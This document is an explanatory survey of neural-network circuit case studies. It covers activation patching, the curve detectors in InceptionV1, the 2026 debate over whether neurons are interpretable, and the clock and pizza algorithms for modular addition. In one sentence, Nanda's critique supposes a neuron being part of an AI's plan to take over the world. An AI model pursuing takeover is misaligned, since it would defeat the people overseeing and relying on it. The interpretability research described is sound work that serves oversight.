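# Circuit case studies: reverse-engineering specific behaviours in neural networks, and what the results establish

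## How a circuit analysis is done

In a circuit case study, researchers take one narrow behaviour of a trained neural network and work out which parts of the network produce it, and how. The behaviour is usually simple enough to describe in one line. For example, a language model ends a sentence with the right one of two names, or a neuron in an image classifier responds to curves. A circuit is the subset of the network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim produces the behaviour. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to work out from a network's learned numbers what procedure it carries out. They often compare this to reconstructing source code from a compiled program.

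The most complete of these studies are walkthroughs, which trace how one trained model computes one behaviour, from input to output. They give evidence for each step, so that a reader can dispute a particular step and another team can rerun it. Researchers have published walkthroughs of an image classifier, tiny networks that only do addition, and language models in commercial use.

### "Zoom In" and its three claims

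The genre began in March 2020 with an essay by a group at the AI company OpenAI. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that researchers stop looking for one simple explanation of a whole network and study single neurons and single weights instead, for thousands of hours if need be. Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and they made three claims:

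- Features are the basic unit of a neural network. A feature is a property of the input, such as an edge or a floppy ear, and it corresponds to a neuron or to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study these circuits rigorously too.
- Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

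Olah and colleagues describe the essay's claims as "deliberately speculative". They gave worked examples for features and circuits, but for universality they had only what they called anecdotal evidence, a couple of low-level features that appeared in several image classifiers. If universality holds, a finding about one network applies to many and the field can build up a catalogue; otherwise, researchers have to start again with each model that matters.

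Olah and colleagues justified working on such small pieces by arguing that it is very hard to say anything about a whole network that is both precise and true. A circuit of a dozen features is small enough that claims about it can be shown to be false, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit a weight. However, a true statement about a dozen features is still far from a true statement about the whole model.

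The nodes of a circuit were originally features, but later studies of language models came to use larger parts of the network as nodes (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*).

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool that lets non-experts experiment on a model's internals. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises that vector layer by layer. Each layer adds two terms:

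new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running sum at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and every component reads from it and adds to it. Since the stream is a sum, an analyst can split the model's final output into contributions from individual components, though a rescaling step complicates the arithmetic.

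Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each layer has several, working in parallel. One pair of matrices, query and key, settles where a head looks. Write QK for their combined effect and x for the vector in the residual stream; then the head scores each position j, as seen from the current position i, by

score(i, j) = xᵢ · QK · xⱼ

and converts the scores into weights A(i, j) that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. Later positions get no weight. A second pair of matrices, value and output, settles what the head copies. With OV for their combined effect, the head adds to the stream at position i

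Σⱼ A(i, j) · OV · xⱼ

Because the two operations are separate, a head can make errors. For example, a single head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" also makes "bay" more likely after "keep … in". The QK matrices make the head attend to "keep" from either "in" or "at". The OV matrices then act on "keep" alone, so they make both "mind" and "bay" more likely in both cases. Elhage and colleagues often found bugs of this kind in one-layer models.

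An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are its neurons. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP layers than with heads, called this a major weakness of their work, and mostly studied models without MLP layers. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

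Neurons often make poor units of analysis because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them could represent 25 different connections between features. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks spread features over several neurons to store more features than they have neurons, and called this superposition. One way around the problem is to train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input. The transcoder has many features, but only a few are active at once. Analysts then trace these features instead of neurons, for instance in attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt. The transcoder only approximates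 the MLP layer, so errors in the approximation can make an explanation based on its features inaccurate.

### From a behaviour to a list of parts

An analysis starts with a behaviour and a score that measures it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines a behaviour as input-output pairs on a specific dataset. The choice of prompts is therefore part of the claim, because a component may do something quite different on other prompts. The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one specific wrong answer. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", it might be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

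Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the probability of the right answer is a more misleading measure than the logit difference. Components add to the residual stream and so, roughly, to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so the same contribution can look trivial in one experiment and decisive in another. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as the parts of the model that only make city names more likely in general.

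Next, the analyst writes two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs. This difference determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that process the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version reveals those that register the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" reveals the components that select which fact about the Colosseum to recall. The experiment misses any component that behaves the same way on both prompts, however much the answer depends on it.

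The bluntest way to locate components is ablation, which means overwriting a component's output and measuring how far the score falls. The replacement may be zeros, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Zeros and averages both remove everything the component was carrying, including information unrelated to the question, such as the fact that the text is in English.

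Activation patching is more selective, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, still ranks it as the main causal technique. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the components' outputs.
2. Run the altered prompt and record the answer.
3. Run the altered prompt again, with one component's output replaced by the saved one.

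If the answer moves towards the clean prompt's answer, the patched component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. When Lincroft and colleagues copy the layer 20 residual stream at "Tower" from an Eiffel Tower prompt into the same layer of a Colosseum prompt, the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Researchers repeat the procedure over layers, positions and many pairs of prompts before drawing conclusions.

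### A patching result in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Let the logit difference, "Paris" minus "Rome", be 3 on the clean Eiffel Tower prompt and −3 on the altered Colosseum prompt. The analyst patches a single attention head, and the difference on the altered prompt rises to 1. The gap between the prompts was 6 and the patch closed 4 of it:

(1 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4/6 = 2/3

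Zhang and Nanda normalise their results so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean score.

The two-thirds figure does not mean that the head does two thirds of the work, because the saved output comes from a run in which every earlier component also saw the clean prompt. The head may just be passing on what those components computed. The figure also doesn't show which logit moved. Suppose "Paris" scored 10 and "Rome" 13 before the patch. Scores of 12 and 11 afterwards would suggest that the head brings in "Paris". Scores of 10 and 9 give the same difference of 1, but in that case the patch has only lowered "Rome", which almost any damage to the model might do, since "Rome" had the higher score to begin with. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

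Patching can also be done in the other direction, by copying altered outputs into the clean run. This tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, whereas copying clean outputs into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Suppose the reverse patch lowers the clean difference only from 3 to 2, a sixth of the gap. A second head may be supplying the same information, so that the model needs only one of them. If two components have to work together, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one spoils the answer. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the circuit.

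A related problem is that ablation can understate a component's effect, because some components contribute little until another is ablated, then partly replace it. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so only 30 per cent was visible.

The way an analyst alters the prompt can change how important a layer appears. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods on GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. One method swapped the subject of the sentence for a similar one, and the other added random noise to the subject's vectors. An earlier study had used noise and located factual recall in the early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found a peak there two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states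 that normal text never produces, and they recommend swaps, though they do not call the noise results illusory. A claim that certain layers matter is therefore specific to a model, a set of prompts and a way of altering them.

### From a list of parts to an explanation

Patching a component changes everything downstream of it, so it doesn't show which connections carry the effect. Path patching restricts the change to the connection between two chosen components. The receiving component gets the patched value, and the rest of the model uses the original one. If patching head A and patching head B both change the answer, A may act only through B, or A may act on the answer directly while B reads from A and boosts the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the answer changes the answer only in the second.

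Analysts tend to work backward. They find the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that feed those, and so on towards the input. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained in different languages, also follows this procedure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to whole sets of paths. They send the altered prompt through every path outside the proposed circuit and divide the resulting change in output by the change when every path receives the altered prompt. A smaller ratio means that the circuit explains more of the model's behaviour.

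These steps identify which parts matter, but not what they compute. For an attention head, the analyst first looks at the attention pattern to see whether the head attends to, say, the landmark or the previous word. The analyst then examines the head's weights. Combining its OV matrices with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits gives a table of how attending to any token changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. If tokens mostly raise their own scores, the head copies. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has some 2.5 billion entries, so analysts rely on summary statistics. Using one of these, Elhage and colleagues judged ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model to be copying. The table does not depend on the choice of prompts, but it is less informative in deeper models, where heads also take input from earlier components.

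The analyst can now state a hypothesis about what each component does, at which position, and which other components' outputs it uses, then test it on new prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with narrow variations and confirming with a wide set that varies everything the hypothesis mentions. The analyst replaces the outputs of all components outside the circuit with their outputs on other prompts and checks that the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. Stricter studies also test completeness (whether the circuit includes everything that matters) and minimality (whether every component in it is needed). There is no agreed pass mark. Heimersheim and Nanda find it more impressive to recover 80 per cent of performance with 1 per cent of the components than 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

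### One-task models and general-purpose models

How much a circuit analysis can explain depends heavily on the model. Some studies use a small network that the researchers trained on a single task, such as adding two numbers. Such a network has learned nothing else, and the researchers can often run it on every possible input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues observed in 2023 that researchers had reverse-engineered toy networks down to the function of every neuron, but had approximate explanations of small parts of state-of-the-art networks. The models that Elhage and colleagues analysed fall between these two kinds because they were trained on ordinary text but had no more than two layers.

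GPT-2 and its successors learned to continue text of every kind. The heads that matter for one type of sentence are also at work on all the others, possibly in another role, and no set of prompts covers everything the model does. A circuit in such a model therefore explains its behaviour on the prompts the researchers tried, and any wider claim needs further experiments. Networks trained on a single task largely avoid this problem, but researchers chose their task, size and training, and a mechanism that forms under those conditions may not form in a model trained on ordinary text.

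## Curve detectors in an image classifier

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, assigns a photograph to a category, such as a breed of dog. Nobody trained it to find curves, but ten neurons in one of its early layers respond to curved outlines. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) devoted a paper, *Curve Detectors*, to these neurons, and the work took months instead of the week they expected.

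The team chose curves because researchers disagreed about whether single neurons track meaningful properties of images. Most researchers accepted that networks like this one learn edge detectors in their first layer, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could make its own test images. The curve-detecting neurons are only a few layers from the input, which let the team follow every connection back to the pixels.

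InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. A neuron therefore works like a small template that slides across the picture. At each position it computes

activation = max(0, bias + Σ weight × input)

where the sum runs over the previous layer's neurons at nearby positions. If the total is negative, the activation is zero and the neuron does not fire.

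### What the neurons respond to

All ten neurons are in a layer called 3b. Each one fires most for curves at a particular orientation, and less as the curve turns away from it. Together, their preferred orientations cover most of the circle. The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour, brightness and texture make little difference. Most of the time they do not fire. The neuron the team studied most closely, number 379 in the layer (written 3b:379), fires in 11 per cent of cases.

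It is easier to show that a neuron fires on curves than to show that it is a curve detector. It might respond to something that tends to accompany curves, or only to curves of one kind. It might also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to something unrelated as well. No single experiment rules out all of these possibilities, so the team ran several.

One method was feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the team rewarded the program for producing varied images. This shows that a curve is enough to make the neuron fire. However, these are extreme images, and the neuron could still respond more weakly to something else.

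The team sorted photographs by how strongly they activated 3b:379. Curves in the right orientation produced the strongest activations. Curves that were too flat or slightly turned produced weaker ones, and totals near zero came mostly from straight lines. The most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Cammarata also labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and his labels separated cleanly by activation level.

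The labels leave some room for doubt. Strong activations are so rare that most of the images the labeller would call curves fall where the neuron fires weakly or not at all, which the team blamed partly on labelling errors. When the team weighted images by their contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. This is plausible, since a closer look found faint curves in many of the images labelled as having none, but it is the weakest part of the case that the neuron has no second function.

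Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly were of clocks, but the activation came from the curves in them. The team found this by multiplying each input from the layer below by its weight, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the neuron's total input. They also checked by rotating photographs. When a curve turned, one neuron's response faded and the response of the neuron tuned to the neighbouring orientation rose.

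Finally, the team drew curves on a computer and varied their orientation and curvature. Simple drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Drawn angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the team rounded off the corner. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to the curve itself rather than to objects such as clock faces or wheels, which the drawings did not contain. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

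### How the weights build a curve

The curve detectors in 3b are the product of several layers:

1. The first two layers, conv2d0 and conv2d1, detect edges and lines at different angles.
2. The third layer, conv2d2, has small curve detectors. Some prefer several curves nested inside one another, which the team believes helps later layers to tolerate different radii. These neurons also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, a fault that the team called an echo.
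3. Layer 3a has detectors for single curves, still with echoes.
4. Layer 3b has the ten detectors described above, which have no echoes.

Olah and colleagues had described the step from 3a to 3b in *Zoom In*. The weights from one neuron in 3a to one in 3b form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. When the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace a curve. The 3b neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that lie along the right arc. Detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the total. Rotating the pattern gives roughly the weights of the next curve detector, so one description covers the family.

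This account of the weights predicts the results from the photographs, including the strongly negative totals for curves facing the wrong way. It is also separate evidence, because an analyst can read the weights without choosing any images.

Neurons are harder to categorise in the next layer, 4a. Neuron 4a:406 looks like a curve detector, but it also has puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The team changed its label from a curve to a tilted circle in three dimensions, and acknowledged that such decisions are partly subjective.

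### A replacement written by hand

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues put their explanation to a harder test by using it to build curve detectors from scratch. Olah wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. He did this without training the network or looking at InceptionV1's weights. When the team showed both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-made neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's curve detectors did.

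An explanation that got the main steps wrong would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors. But the comparison covers only responses to drawings. It does not measure how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the hand-made neurons replaced its own, so it does not show how much of the network's performance the explanation recovers.

The hand-made detectors also handled colours and textures poorly, whereas the natural ones largely ignore them. The explanation captured the geometry of curve detection better than the way the network makes its detectors robust. Two networks can also give similar responses through different steps, so the match shows only that the team's procedure can detect curves. Evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same procedure has to come from its weights.

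The ten neurons also leave two large ranges of orientation poorly covered, and neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations fill these gaps only partly. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton applied a sparse autoencoder to these layers. This is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many features, few of them active at once. The autoencoder revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps, and it split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. A complete account of curves in InceptionV1 therefore seems to require more than a list of easily interpreted neurons.

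### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers cited it for years as a sign that networks mix unrelated things in one neuron. Cammarata, by then at the interpretability startup Goodfire, withdrew that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He now thinks the neuron detects a V-shaped contour found in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle.

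The V shape accounts for several other responses. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces excite the neuron, while rounded shapes inhibit it. The Hindustan Times (2026) adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cat legs, which Olah and colleagues had also listed, fit the description less obviously. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. This is a weaker claim than that the neuron detects any V. Drawings of plain V shapes would help to distinguish the two claims, much as drawn curves did for 3b:379.

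Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit that had introduced the idea of superposition. In it, a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons, and he and Olah had thought the network was storing the feature where later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that he never saw another circuit like it.

His alternative is a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing extends to something related, and then to something related to that. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The result can look arbitrary to someone who sees only the two ends of the chain. Under superposition there would be no such chain, because the network groups unrelated things.

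He retrained InceptionV1 with a different architecture but the same size and training data, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This suggests that the architecture made much of the original layer hard to interpret, though the result comes from a modified network. He also retrained the original design, tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find, and concluded that they too were coming to respond to neighbouring concepts.

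### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

The essay's most widely quoted number is about Qwen3-32B, a language model whose neurons can have positive or negative activations, whereas a neuron in InceptionV1 either fires or stays at zero. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a neuron pole as one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. By this count, a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative has two clean poles.

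Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and cautions against relying heavily on the number. The number depends on how weak an activation must be to be excluded from the audit, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages.

Press reports compare the 90 per cent with the roughly 2 per cent of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, points out that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. The Hindustan Times reports that when Cammarata re-examined that model with current tools, he found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. Better tools and looser or different criteria may therefore explain much of the increase,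 and newer models may explain the rest.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. This objection is especially relevant to recursive generalization. If a chain of loosely related offshoots counts as one function, an analyst who looks for long enough can probably find a link between most things. Some of the links are hard to dismiss, though. One neuron fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text, and when Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

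Nanda also worried that even if every label were right, the picture might be incomplete, because researchers may understand only some of what a neuron does and because neurons act in combination. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Other critics objected to the essay's optimism. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it amounted to little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

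### The technical paper and outside tests

The companion paper that Cammarata had promised came out on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy.

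These tests are more demanding than judging whether a label sounds right, because a vague description would lead to bad predictions. But they work best for strong activations, and distinguishing a neuron's preferred text from random text is fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single or dominant role. They also state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so the paper supports a more moderate version of the essay's claim.

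Work from outside Goodfire supports a similar view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases because the tool is called John the Ripper. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts on different occasions.

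The sparsity result looks less favourable in larger models. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single token therefore involves far more neurons in the larger model, however clear each neuron is. Goodfire's figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also leaves out a shared expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8 per cent. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90 per cent estimate with a labelling study, which they have not yet published.

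## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain a network's whole computation, rather than one small part of it, such as curve detection in InceptionV1. They studied a one-layer transformer that they had trained only to add modulo 113. Totals wrap round at 113, as hours do at 12, so 50 + 90 gives 140 − 113 = 27.

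The network reads "a b =" and gives its answer at the equals sign. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50. The network has four attention heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. The team trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

For thousands of passes through the training data, the network got the training pairs right but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. It suggests that the network had found a general method, which the team set out to identify.

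### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. It does this on several circles at once. Each circle has a frequency k, a whole number, and moving from one number to the next turns the point by k/113 of a full circle. With w = 2πk/113, the steps are:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b as cos(wb) and sin(wb).
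2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. The output weights compare the result with every possible answer c:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies to get the logit for c.

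A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the network needs no extra step to handle the wrap-around.

The second step requires multiplication, which an MLP layer can only approximate. Attention makes multiplication easier, because a head multiplies the vector it copies by an attention weight. If the weight varies with the cosine of one number and the vector contains the cosine of the other, the head's output contains the product of the two cosines.

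### Adding 50 and 90

The network that the team studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 50 lies 14 × 50 = 700 steps of 1/113 of a turn from zero. Leaving out six full turns gives 22/113 of a turn, or about 70 degrees. In the same way, 90 lies at 17/113, or about 54 degrees. The trigonometric identities then give

cos(w·140) = 0.341 × 0.586 − 0.940 × 0.811 = −0.563

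sin(w·140) = 0.940 × 0.586 + 0.341 × 0.811 = 0.827

These are the coordinates of a point 39/113 of the way round the circle, which is also where 27 lies. The score for 27 is therefore (−0.563)² + 0.827², which is 1 after rounding.

One frequency would not be enough to pick out the answer reliably. At frequency 14, the numbers 19 and 35 are immediately next to 27 on the circle and score 0.998. The other frequencies arrange the numbers differently:

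| Frequency | Score for 27 | Score for 19 or 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The totals weight every frequency equally. The trained network weights them somewhat differently, but only the right answer gets the maximum from all five.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablation

The team first examined the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding and found sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of these. The matrix that maps neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55 per cent of the size of the full matrix.

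Next, the team measured the neurons' activations along those ten directions. The activations followed the cosine and sine of w(a+b), as they should if the account is right, with 93 to 98 per cent of the variance explained. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Most individual neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, products of sines and cosines at one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Two attention heads helped with the multiplication, and the other two mainly made the embeddings larger.

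The ablations tested whether the network depends on this structure. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the parts the explanation left out were slightly harming the network's performance. Removing the ten directions from the MLP layer's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

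Few circuit studies have had evidence this strong. The weights, activations and ablations all support the same formula, and the team could check every pair of inputs. The explanation is less exact for individual neurons. Products of sines and cosines describe the outputs of most neurons but fit the remaining 79 less well. They also do not show how a ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, produces those outputs.

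The team repeated the analysis on four networks with different random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. The algorithm also appeared in networks with two layers, other moduli and other amounts of training data, though the cosine formula fitted some of them less closely. One network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs used only two frequencies, and the formula explained 64 per cent of the variance in its logits.

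### What happened before the jump

Because the team knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only its final five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and the five frequencies played no part. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost its memorised answers.

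The team attributed this last phase to weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, because memorising needed larger weights than the general algorithm. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok. The sudden jump in accuracy therefore came from a mechanism that had been growing for thousands of passes.

The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. It adds that researchers usually derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues did the same, and acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come.

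### Clocks and pizzas

In all of these experiments, networks trained with weight decay that learned to add used some version of the Fourier algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that the task alone does not determine this solution, because a small change in the network's design can lead to another one. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight regardless of their values. Both kinds usually placed the numbers on circles, but they used the circles differently.

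Networks with ordinary attention tended to add angles as described above, a method Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. Networks with constant attention, where a head can't multiply one number's vector by a weight that depends on the other number, tended to use what the team called the pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers.

On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 7 + 11 all equal 6 (the last after wrapping round). The midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 3 to 9 through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so a network can find the sum from the line nearest to the midpoint. The lines divide the disc into slices, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza. Which side of the centre the midpoint is on doesn't matter, so the network needs absolute values rather than multiplication. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |x|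 = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. This is a problem when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the dial, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums but the same midpoint, the centre. Pizza networks reduce the problem by using several circles, because numbers that are far apart on one are often closer on another. In a pizza network with frequencies 14 and 35 from the earlier example, the numbers 50 and 90 would be close together at frequency 14, where the factor is 0.99, and far apart at frequency 35, where it is 0.34.

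Circular embeddings are not enough to identify the algorithm, so Zhong and colleagues used two other tests. They first checked whether the logit of the right answer depended on the difference between a and b, as only the pizza formula predicts. On a scale where 0 means the logit depends entirely on the difference, a typical network with constant attention scored 0.17 and a typical one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. They then compared how the logits respond to small changes in a's embedding and in b's. The responses should match in a pizza network, since it uses only the midpoint of the two embeddings, but generally not in a clock network. The similarity was 99 per cent with constant attention and 33 per cent with ordinary attention.

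The team also reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent. This is good evidence about the outputs, but weaker evidence about the computation inside the network. The team defined pizza networks by their output pattern because several internal circuits can produce it, and the circuit they found in a real network was more complicated than their idealised version.

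Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention gradually and found that networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as it increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms, using some circles as clocks and others as pizzas. Many fitted neither description. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only about 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The team left most of the other solutions unexplained.

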